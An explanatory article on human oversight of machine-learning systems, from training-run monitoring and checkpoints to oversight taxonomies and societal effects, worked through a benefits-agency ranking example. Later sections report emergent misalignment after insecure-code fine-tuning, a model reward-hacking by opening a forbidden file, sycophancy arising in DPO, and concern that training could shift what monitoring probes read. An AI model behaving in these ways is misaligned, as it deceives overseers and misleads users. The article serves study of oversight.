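# Human oversight of machine-learning systems, from training to effects on society

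## What can human oversight of a learned predictor mean?

Human oversight of machine learning is the work people do to watch a system that has learned from data, judge whether its output is good enough to act on, and correct, restrict or stop the system when it is not. Most of these systems are predictors, such as a bank's fraud-scoring system or a program that marks suspect regions on a medical scan. Large language models are predictors too, since they predict the next piece of a text. Hospitals, companies and public bodies act on large numbers of such predictions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It is less clear what the overseer should do, because "human oversight" can mean an engineer halting a training run, a caseworker signing a letter, an analyst tracking error rates or a parliament deciding that a system should no longer be used.

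### How developers fit a predictor

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 claims a year. Some contain mistakes or false statements that lead to overpayment, but the agency has only enough investigators to examine 5,000. It wants them to examine the claims most likely to be overpaid, so it commissions a model to rank the claims.

The developers start from past claims that investigators have already examined, say 20,000 of them. For each claim they have a list of numbers (months since the last review, changes of address, size of household and so on) and a label, which is 1 if the investigator found an overpayment and 0 if not. A learned predictor is a function whose parameters come from fitting to data of this kind, and which turns an input into a score, label, ranking or text. A simple one multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to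 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b)}}$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s and the constant $b$ are the parameters, and the score $s$ estimates the probability that an investigator would find an overpayment. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary, so the scores are useless.

Training improves the parameters in small steps. The error on each claim is usually measured, for this kind of model, as $-\log s$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-s)$ when it is 0, so a confident wrong score produces a very large error. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error would change with a slight change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For this model, the gradient entry for weight $w_j$ on a single claim is $(s-y)x_j$, where $y$ is the label. Suppose a claimant with three changes of address gets a score of 0.2, but the investigator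 found an overpayment, so the label is 1. The entry for the address weight is $(0.2-1)\times 3=-2.4$. With a step size of 0.01, that weight rises by 0.024, and the next claimant who has moved house often scores slightly higher. The computer goes through the 20,000 claims many times. During training, the developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment that they can test or return to.

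A neural network has thousands to many billions of parameters and a more complicated formula, but the procedure is the same. The practical difference for an overseer is that a developer can read the simple model's weight on address changes directly, while a large network has no single corresponding weight to read.

The model learned to treat moving house as suspicious from its labels, not from a rule that someone wrote. Each label records whether an investigator found an overpayment. This is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters, which here is whether the claim really was wrong. If investigators used to search the files from one district more thoroughly than the rest, they found more overpayments there, and its residents now get higher scores as a result.

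### From scores to decisions to effects

A score affects people only when the agency uses it to make a decision. The agency's rule is to sort the year's claims by score and investigate the top 5,000. The agency chooses this rule, which is not part of the model's training. The same model would affect claimants differently if a high score led to a friendly reminder letter rather than a stop on payments.

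Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 claims contain an overpayment. If the agency picked 5,000 claims at random, its investigators would find about 150 of them. With the model they find 1,500, ten times as many, but the other 3,500 people under investigation were not overpaid. If the agency suspends payment while it investigates, those 3,500 households wait for their money. Suppose also that lone parents account for 10,000 of the claims and 1,500 of the investigations. Their chance of being investigated is then 15%, against just under 4% for everyone else. A caseworker who reads one file at a time cannot see that difference. Judging whether it is defensible requires these counts and other facts, such as how often investigations of lone parents find an overpayment. Over some years, a few people stop claiming money they are entitled to, advice centres fill up, and the results of the investigations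 become the labels for the next model.

The agency has four places where a person can look at all this and do something about it.

At the training level, developers and their managers see the data, the labels, the error during training and each checkpoint's test results. They can choose another label, drop an input, stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. At the case level, a caseworker sees one claim with its score and can override the model by replacing or disregarding its output. At the operational level, a team sees aggregate results from the running system, including how many investigations find something and how the mix of claims shifts from month to month. It can move the cut-off, order retraining or switch the ranking off. At the societal level, auditors, legislators and claimants' organisations see who is investigated and with what result, and those with the power to do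 so can change the system's purpose or forbid the system.

The levels of oversight are poor substitutes for each other. A caseworker may learn that a woman moved three times in a year to get away from a violent partner, which no dashboard records. An analyst may see the share of successful investigations fall from 30% to 12% after a housing reform made half the city move, while any one caseworker sees what looks like a run of bad luck. The cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome that makes a fitted model less accurate.

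### The three models of 2019

The best-known vocabulary for sorting such jobs comes from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of outside experts appointed by the European Commission. The guidelines include human agency and oversight among their seven requirements and list three ways to achieve oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. On 8 April 2019, the day the group presented the guidelines, the Commission endorsed the requirements in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines the three models in a footnote in nearly the same words.

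Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. According to the footnote, this is "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. At the benefits agency, a person could intervene in each of the 5,000 investigations, but doing so for all 100,000 claims would defeat the purpose of having a model.

Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and that they monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion staff have, and ensuring that somebody can override a decision.

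Inspecting a model in training therefore belongs to human-on-the-loop. The footnote does not mention training, but fitting the parameters is central to the design of a learned predictor, and a developer who sees a bad test result and returns to an earlier checkpoint is intervening in the design cycle. The analysts who watch the live system are also on the loop, so the label covers two jobs that different people do with different tools, possibly years apart. Reviewing social effects belongs to human-in-command, where the footnote's wording is explicit. Whoever is in command also decides what caseworkers may do, so a weak decision at that level can leave caseworkers able only to sign off on cases.

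The Commission's guidance, which was not legally binding, included a rule of thumb that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, all else equal, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The guidance also called for supervision in proportion to the potential harm, and contrasted a bad book recommendation with a misdiagnosed cancer.

### Older uses of the words

The idea of a person supervising a machine while it works is much older than these guidelines. Human-factors engineers call it supervisory control and have studied it for decades in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) takes the two basic activities in its account, monitoring and intervention, from that literature. The oldest work it cites for the pair is a 1978 study by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank.

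*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the "loop" vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person's place in or on the loop bears on whether a use of force is lawful. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) gives a more hostile account. It says that "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers then took up "on the loop" to put people at a greater distance from it. The essay's example of a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air-defence officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. The essay expresses doubt that a person in, on or near the loop could really oversee a complex system that includes AI.

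"Human-in-command" has a different origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, put it forward in its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (31 May 2017). In the EESC's press release, Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained the phrase as meaning that people should "retain control over these machines at all times" and should also decide "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life. These are different powers, because keeping control at all times requires someone ready to switch the system off, while a minister can decide whether the agency uses a ranking model at all without having access to the model.

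The expert group kept mainly to Muller's "if, when and how", but others have used the phrase differently. In June 2018, as Agence Europe reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller connected being "in command" with the requirement that a machine may take a decision only if a human being can explain its reasons. An EESC position paper from January 2019 (EESC, 2019) returned to control at all times, as did a later statement on driverless vehicles published by European Interest. It is hard to see what constant control of a driverless vehicle would consist of. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* comes closest to the expert group's 2019 sense. It describes an organisation that shapes how it uses and evaluates a system over time, taking account of goals and social impact.

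This matters in practice. If the head of the benefits agency can cancel the ranking model tomorrow but can't explain a single score, she is in command by the expert group's definition but not by Muller's 2018 remark.

Later sources have also narrowed the meaning of human-on-the-loop. AI Forum New Zealand defines it as watching behaviour and outputs in real time. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle that cites the 2019 guidelines as its source, reduces it to ongoing monitoring. Both omit the design cycle, which was the only part of the three models that included training.

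### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux object that computer scientists use "in the loop" to describe both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, though the two have very different effects on the output. They would drop the spatial metaphor and classify people by what would happen without them.

A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. Such a person acts as a gate, and their contribution is called constitutive. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, without outside intervention, and the person can prevent, change or override that output or act on the process itself. Such a person acts as a switch, and their contribution is called corrective.

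Baum and Laux apply this distinction to the classic ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, which runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this increase in machine authority is a step like any other, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the human's role in kind, from a gate that the action must pass through to a switch that can stop it.

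An easy way to check this at the benefits agency is to let the caseworker fall ill. Under level 5 the letters that open investigations pile up on her desk. Under level 6, with a window of 48 hours, all of them go out on the third day. As long as she is at work and agrees with the model, nobody outside could tell the two arrangements apart. (By this test, incidentally, the engineers' original human "in the loop", the one who could halt the system, was on the loop all along.)

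Routine sign-off is a harder case. Suppose a caseworker clicks "approve" 200 times a day and reads nothing. Baum and Laux count her as in the loop, because no letter goes out without her click. They compare her with a supervisor who watches attentively but whose approval the process does not require. On a day when the supervisor does nothing, she makes no causal difference to the letters. But she would have stopped a faulty one, and Baum and Laux hold that much of effective oversight consists in this. Whether a person is causally necessary to a decision therefore does not settle whether her oversight is useful.

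Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that human oversight is always a corrective role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the operation consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the AI's risks substantially. Someone who is bored and just clicks through does not meet this definition. One person may both oversee the process and carry out a step it needs in order to run, but Baum and Laux regard this combination as a design problem. Having to act for the process to run makes it harder to keep a distance from it and increases exposure to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They recommend a structurally independent overseer higher up, or tools that show the caseworker where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

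The claim is partly true by definition. If oversight means supervising a process from outside, the overseer is not part of that process. But a caseworker who reads every file and refuses one investigation in six is overseeing the model in any ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux can only say that she does so in her second role. This is a minor drawback, and the definition is useful because it means an organisation cannot claim to have oversight merely because it has installed an "approve" button.

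A more serious difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the answer depends on what one counts as part of the process. Their example is an autonomous car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but neither for emergency braking as it happens, though whoever can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand still has influence.

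In the benefits example, too, the caseworker's role depends on which process is meant. She is a gate for the process "open an investigation", since she must approve it, but she has no role in the process "score the claims". No human is a gate or a switch for the 95,000 claims that the model ranks low, because the agency pays them without review. An agency that says a human approves every decision has usually counted only the decisions to act. Baum and Laux cite a legal example, the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision, even though the score is still only a number to be passed to someone else.

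Baum and Laux distinguish switches by timing. Synchronous oversight corrects an output before it takes effect. If a supervisor reviews the week's letters on Friday and the agency posts them on Monday, the oversight is still synchronous, with some latency. Asynchronous oversight comes after the output takes effect and changes future behaviour. An analyst who reads the results for March and raises the cut-off does not help the people who got letters that month. Anticipatory oversight sets limits in advance. For example, the agency might bar the model from selecting anyone investigated in the past year.

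Every design decision constrains the future in some way, so anticipatory oversight must be distinguished from design. Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a live process, that they fit one particular setting, and above all that people can revise them in light of what the system does. They treat an irrevocable choice as design, and would presumably say the same of a single approval before launch. The University of York counts such approval as one of the two main ways to exercise human control. Before operation, people assess whether a technology is ethical, safe, legal and well enough understood to deploy. For software agents that act fast and at scale, Baum and Laux suspect that setting limits may remain viable where reacting does not, but they leave developing that idea for later.

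Their taxonomy also has a second dimension, how the person thinks. In a complementary arrangement, the human could have reached the same judgment by independent means. In a hybrid one, the judgment could not have had the same content without the system. Their example is an intensive-care clinician who can overrule an early-warning system, but whose sense of which patients are in danger has formed over years of following its alerts. Similarly, a benefits investigator who has spent five years on files the model picked might come to find frequent movers suspicious, as the model does. She would then be checking the model's work partly against a judgment that the model had shaped. The second dimension is there to capture this weakness, because she would still be a perfectly good switch by the causal test.

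### A definition with staff and a purpose

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight starting from its purpose, which a person's place in the causal chain does not settle. The definition came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. The group consists of twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, including Baum and Laux.

Human oversight, in this definition, is a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when the risk warrants it according to professional judgment, established criteria or the law. They may use technology to help them, and the work is often spread across several parts of an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely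 and less severe.

"Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a colleague who happens to notice something odd doesn't count. "Distributed" goes beyond simpler definitions. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes human oversight in its slides as "the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring", which a single person at a screen could satisfy. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an operator may watch single outputs while a specialist takes the borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over months.

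Effective human oversight can mean three things, some more demanding than others. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the human finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where people intervene on the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. An agency that promises "human oversight" of its ranking could mean any of these, and they differ a great deal in what a caseworker must be able to do.

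The framework separates a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. In its example, a radiologist in the task layer uses a tool that flags possible bleeding on a head scan. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift belong to the oversight layer. The layers are defined by role, so the first radiologist also enters the oversight layer whenever she rejects a flag or reports a pattern of bad ones.

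Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. Real-time oversight halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers many cases at once and leads people to recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or to change the task and the organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulatory and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, which can hardly happen in real time. The example seems a better guide to what they mean than the description.

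They also turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who decides what at which threshold exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A causal diagram with two switches would not have revealed this risk. The test is modest, though, because they applied their own template and did not measure harm before or after.

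### Where the schemes disagree

The table classifies the same jobs at the benefits agency under all three schemes. None of the writers discusses benefit claims, so the entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Job at the agency | European Commission | Baum and Laux | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, developers return to an earlier checkpoint | On the loop (design cycle) | Outside the taxonomy | Outside the definition, which concerns use |
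| A caseworker must approve each investigation | In the loop | Gate; not oversight in itself | Task layer, and real-time oversight when she checks and overrides |
| A supervisor has 48 hours to stop a letter | On the loop | Synchronous switch | Real-time |
| Analysts raise the cut-off after a monthly review | On the loop | Asynchronous switch | Systemic |
| Managers bar repeat investigations within a year, and revisit the rule | On the loop or in command | Anticipatory | No layer of its own |
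| A compliance officer finds a breach of the law and orders retraining | In command | Asynchronous switch | Compliance |
| The ministry ends the ranking because of its effect on lone parents | In command | A switch on the whole process | Compliance, or the wider setting of regulators and government |

In the row for the approving caseworker, the sources disagree about whether her position provides oversight. The expert group treated a human in the loop as one way of achieving it. Baum and Laux deny that the position achieves oversight by itself, and Gaube and colleagues say it depends on what she does in practice. The evidence that people approve machine outputs without much thought would support the later writers if it is strong, but its strength is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

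The 2019 scheme, though vague elsewhere, is still the most useful of the three for the ministry's decision, because only the expert group made the decision not to use a system part of the definition of oversight. Baum and Laux can classify the act, since a switch may act on the process itself, but they class ending a system for its social effects much like any other correction. Gaube and colleagues mention monitoring fairness between groups as a longer-term task and place their framework inside a larger system of regulators and government. They also say that overseers need an answer for cases where meaningful oversight is impossible.

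For everyday purposes, the schemes combine well enough. Baum and Laux's test defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" in a way that two people can check and agree on. "In command" is most useful in the expert group's sense of authority over the whole system and its use. Gaube and colleagues' layers assign responsibility for each kind of correction, and the standard for all of this oversight is whether harm goes down.

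The fit is poorest at the training level. Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation and set aside the developer's design choices. They and Gaube and colleagues do cover training indirectly, when a problem in use leads to retraining. By then the agency has been sending letters for months, based on a label that someone chose before the first letter went out. The label also affects later checks of the system. When the analysts report that 30% of investigations succeed, they are counting overpayments that investigators found, which is what the developers trained the model to predict.

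## What can people see and change while a model is being trained?

The developers at the benefits agency choose their label before training starts, and most of what they can monitor afterwards does not test that choice. They can see how closely the scores fit the labels and how far each step moves the parameters. These measurements are useful for detecting a training run that is failing. When training is going smoothly, it is harder to find out what the model is learning from the data, and the methods for doing so are newer and less reliable.

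### One step of training

Every training step applies one rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step size that the developers set. For the overpaid claimant with three changes of address and a score of 0.2, the gradient entry for the address weight was $-2.4$, so a learning rate of 0.01 raised that weight by 0.024. Suppose the model has one other input, months since the last review, which for her is 12. The gradient entries for the review weight and the constant $b$ are then $(0.2-1)\times 12=-9.6$ and $-0.8$, so the same step raises them by 0.096 and 0.008. The model would then score her claim at 0.46, and its error on the claim, which developers call the loss, would fall from 1.61 to 0.77.

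That is a large change to make because of one household. Developers therefore watch the gradient norm, which is the gradient's length as a vector, here $\sqrt{2.4^2+9.6^2+0.8^2}\approx 9.9$. Many also clip the gradient. If the norm exceeds a threshold $c$, the program multiplies the gradient by $c/\|g\|$, which shortens the step and keeps its direction. With $c=1$, the claimant's score would go from 0.20 to 0.22. In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, so a single odd claim counts for less. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, starts from the usual textbook picture of a smooth curve, where the steps get smaller by themselves as the curve flattens. Clipping handles the places where the gradient suddenly becomes huge.

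### Loss spikes

The loss sometimes jumps during training, and a model with one parameter $w$ and loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, shows how this can happen. The gradient is $aw$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$. As long as $\eta a$ is below 2, $w$ shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If $\eta a$ is above 2, each step moves $w$ to the opposite side of zero and further away from it. For example, with $\eta = 0.95$ and $a = 3$, each step multiplies $w$ by $-1.85$ and the loss by about 3.4.

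In a real model the curvature varies, so a training run can jump out of a sharply curved region into a flatter one and stabilize there. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with two weights and the same learning rate. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of $2/0.95\approx 2.11$. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether the spikes in large training runs have this cause.

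So engineers have had to deal with spikes without an agreed theory of them. Meta's record of training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is unusually open. In 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full logbook of day-to-day training. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that when the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They picked restart points after which the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) shrank instead of growing without bound. Early in the run they also cut the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a simpler update method, but progress stalled and they switched back. Much of the work was dealing with ordinary hardware trouble, and failing machines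 led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* puts the job's uptime between 51.7% and 58.9%.

Google's engineers encountered roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a gentler method used for Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model. The training program skips the affected update and mixes the data back in at random later. Ling's developers also distinguish narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower test results to near chance.

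Reading the data behind a spike is often useful. *TokenSmith* (2025) presents a tool that retrieves batches by step number, and cites the developers of the open model OLMo, who inspected the batches behind spikes and found sequences with repeated strings of words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to very monotonous text, such as a single token (a word or piece of a word) filling the model's entire input. The Mellum2 team also saw regular *downward* spikes, sixteen in each phase of training, because their software had sorted the data so that duplicate texts landed at the same place in each of sixteen portions. Removing the duplicates would have been awkward, so the team left them in.

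Other spikes remain unexplained. In their published notes on training a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin's engineers describe a small jump in the loss, which never returned to its old level. "Everyone has told us this is Bad News," they wrote. They tried skipping the step where it happened, then tried a different update method, which looked promising for a while but also failed.

By 2026, software had taken over the routine part of this work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that restarted a 375-billion-parameter training run from the latest checkpoint whenever the loss spiked. At around step 199,555, for example, the loss rose to roughly twenty times its usual 0.9, and the monitor restarted the run from step 199,500. A thousand steps later, it restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, and the run got past that stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers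 had deliberately set no limit on restarts, because repeated failure at one step shows that an engineer should investigate and decide how far to go back. They rolled back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times in all.

Rewinding also hides instability from anyone who inspects only the path that led to the final model. In the first phase of that run, 69% of the episodes of instability happened on branches that the developers later discarded, which is a good reason to keep a logbook.

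### What a healthy curve leaves out

Decisions made to keep training stable can also change what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues left parts of a large text collection out of OPT's training data, partly because those parts had caused gradient spikes in a smaller model. This may have been sensible engineering, but gradient norms don't measure whether the discarded text was useful for training.

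*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports on adapting DeepSeek's V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. Its dashboard separates readings on the training process from readings on what the model can do. Every 500 steps, it logs the loss, the gradient norm, hardware use and the number of invalid results in the training arithmetic. The readings on the model's abilities include small sets of optimisation problems, 200 programming problems and a fixed sample of ordinary prose, which would show whether the model was forgetting general language. The developers made the decisions themselves. For instance, if the model's code got steadily worse, a developer might pause the specialised training, look at the recent data and change the mixture of training data.

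An example in the same report shows why the loss is not enough. In a problem about which sites to open and which customers each should serve, the correct program finds a minimum cost of 590. A program that omits the cost of opening sites gets 315, and one that omits the capacity limits gets 565. In all three cases the solver correctly reports that it has found the optimum for the problem it was given. Similarly, a low training loss shows only that the model does well on the objective it was given, which may be wrong or incomplete.

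Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, give a medical example in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. Detecting drains fits those labels as well as detecting disease does, so the training loss could not reveal which the classifier had learned. When tested on patients with every combination of collapsed lung and drain, the classifier was right 33.3% of the time in the group where it did worst, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

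Some internal signals track model quality rather closely. In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) measured the gradient norm in the last layer of 25 image classifiers and found a correlation of about $-0.85$ with accuracy, meaning that models with smaller gradients tended to be more accurate. They call the result illustrative and promise a fuller study. They also measured accuracy only on images from the same collection as the training data, where a model that had learned to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would presumably also have small gradients.

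### Testing the checkpoints

The most direct remedy is to test checkpoints from the run on things other than the task. In early stopping, an old use of this idea, developers measure the error on examples held back from training and stop when it starts to rise, because from then on the model is memorising. Recent work tests checkpoints for side effects that the error on the task would not reveal.

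In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after further training on examples of insecure code, sometimes answered unrelated questions by talking about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, running each training twice with different random seeds. They then tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about a gun after training on insecure code. Another language model scored how well aligned each completion was.

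Only two of the twelve open models showed the effect with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The timing of the effect matters for oversight. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps of a run of about 40 steps and looked for the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8, when the model had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. The average over the seven runs with misalignment was also 93%. Stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of the skill in five of these runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two.

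This is encouraging because early stopping needs no access to a model's internals and works with ordinary checkpoints. But a result of "not significantly worse" on a few hundred completions doesn't show that a model is safe, and the two language models that Schreiber and Goldstein used to check the scoring agreed only moderately. When they used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of one large model, Qwen3-235B, did about as badly as the fully trained version. Training had already changed the model in a way that the ordinary prompts did not reveal. In a second set of experiments, on medical data, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

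Customers who train a model through a company's service may not get checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein could only turn down the learning rate. Reducing it to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

### Changing what the model learns from

When people stop a training run or rewind it to an earlier checkpoint, they are choosing among models that training has already produced. Developers can also pause a run on safety grounds, or require a safety case before it continues, but that decision is as much about the organisation as the model. To get a model that training would not otherwise have produced, people have to change the data, the labels or the judgments used in place of labels.

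One simple way to change the training data is to change its proportions. The *SLAI T-Rex* schedule raises the share of operations research from 10% to 40% in the middle stretch of training, as the developers planned beforehand. At the benefits agency, the label needs more attention than the mixture. Investigators could examine a random sample of claims with equal care in every district, so that the label no longer depends on where they used to search hardest. This would take investigators' time, and adjusting the learning rate is not a substitute for it.

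Some tasks have no label that anyone could write down in advance, such as a helpful answer to a question about benefits. Here developers often show people two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce people's choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the fraud score's formula applied to the difference between two scores. If the reward model gives A 1.0 and B 1.5, it predicts that a person will choose A 38% of the time. If the person chooses A, training raises $r_A$ and lowers $r_B$. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few thousand choices can thus change a model's answers to millions of people, which makes comparing answers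 one of the most powerful and least visible forms of human intervention.

The method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Suppose one answer about eligibility is correct but hesitant and another is wrong but confident, and the person comparing them can check the rules in 30% of cases and otherwise picks the more confident answer. The wrong answer then wins 70% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices scores it higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards confident errors. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Expertise, more time or better tools for checking would help, because people could then check more than 30% of cases. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as Fel and colleagues note, which is a problem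 even when they could check the rules.

Developers can also replace the human judge. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists AI evaluators and automated checks, such as software tests, as other sources of reward. It also warns that a reinforcement-learning run can continue without reliably improving the model. Fel and colleagues show that training can go badly wrong even when the check works perfectly. They rewarded a language model for reaching a target number by arithmetic, and told it not to open a file that contained the target. The check judged the answers correctly but did not cover how the model got them. Within ten updates, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions fell to zero.

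### Tracing behaviour back to data

When a model does something unwanted, a developer would like to know which examples taught it that. For the agency's simple model there is an exact answer for each step. A step on past claim $i$ changes the weighted sum for another claim $j$, before the formula squeezes it into a score, by

$$\eta\,(y_i-s_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

where $y_i$ is the label, $s_i$ is the score, and $x_i\cdot x_j$ multiplies the two claims' inputs pairwise and adds up the products (counting the constant as an input of 1). Suppose a new claimant has also moved three times but had a review two months ago. The earlier step on the first claimant raised her sum by $0.01\times 0.8\times(9+24+1)=0.27$. By adding up such contributions over the whole of training, a developer could list the past claims that did most to make her look suspicious. For large networks, researchers use approximations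 built on the same comparison, with the gradients of two examples in place of their inputs.

Tracing worked for loss spikes because a repeated token is easy to recognise once someone looks. Sycophancy has been harder to trace. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Fel and colleagues reproduced the result. The test measures how often the model gives in when told that its answer to a factual question is wrong. An AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs, and more often in the answers marked as *worse*. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

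The suspected cause is how the developers made the pairs. In most pairs, a large model wrote the better answer and a small model wrote the worse one, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. DPO trains the model on the differences between the better and worse answers, including differences too faint to see in any one pair. Developers reading the pairs one at a time cannot see the pattern, just as a caseworker reading one file at a time cannot see that lone parents are investigated four times as often.

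### Reading the model's internals

People may be able to detect a trait in the model's activations even if the data do not reveal it. A linear probe computes a score, $v\cdot z+b$, from a layer's activations $z$, with the weights $v$ and constant $b$ chosen so that the score is high when a concept such as harmfulness is present. An easy way to get $v$ is to take the average activations over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. When the concept is a character trait, such as sycophancy, researchers call the resulting direction a persona vector. By measuring activations along this direction at successive checkpoints, they can track the trait before it becomes obvious in the model's answers.

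People can also use a trait's vector to change what a model learns. Preventative steering adds the vector to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the parameters to encode the trait, and removes it afterwards. This had moderate success against OLMo 3's sycophancy. Fel and colleagues did better with a penalty that discouraged the model from relying on the sycophancy direction during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Sycophancy stayed at its pre-DPO level, and the model kept the gains in ability. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

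The worry about such methods is that training might change the activations that the probe reads. To measure this, Fel and colleagues use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a probe scores two harmful answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is $5/6\approx 0.83$. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a detector below that usually scores the harmless answer higher.

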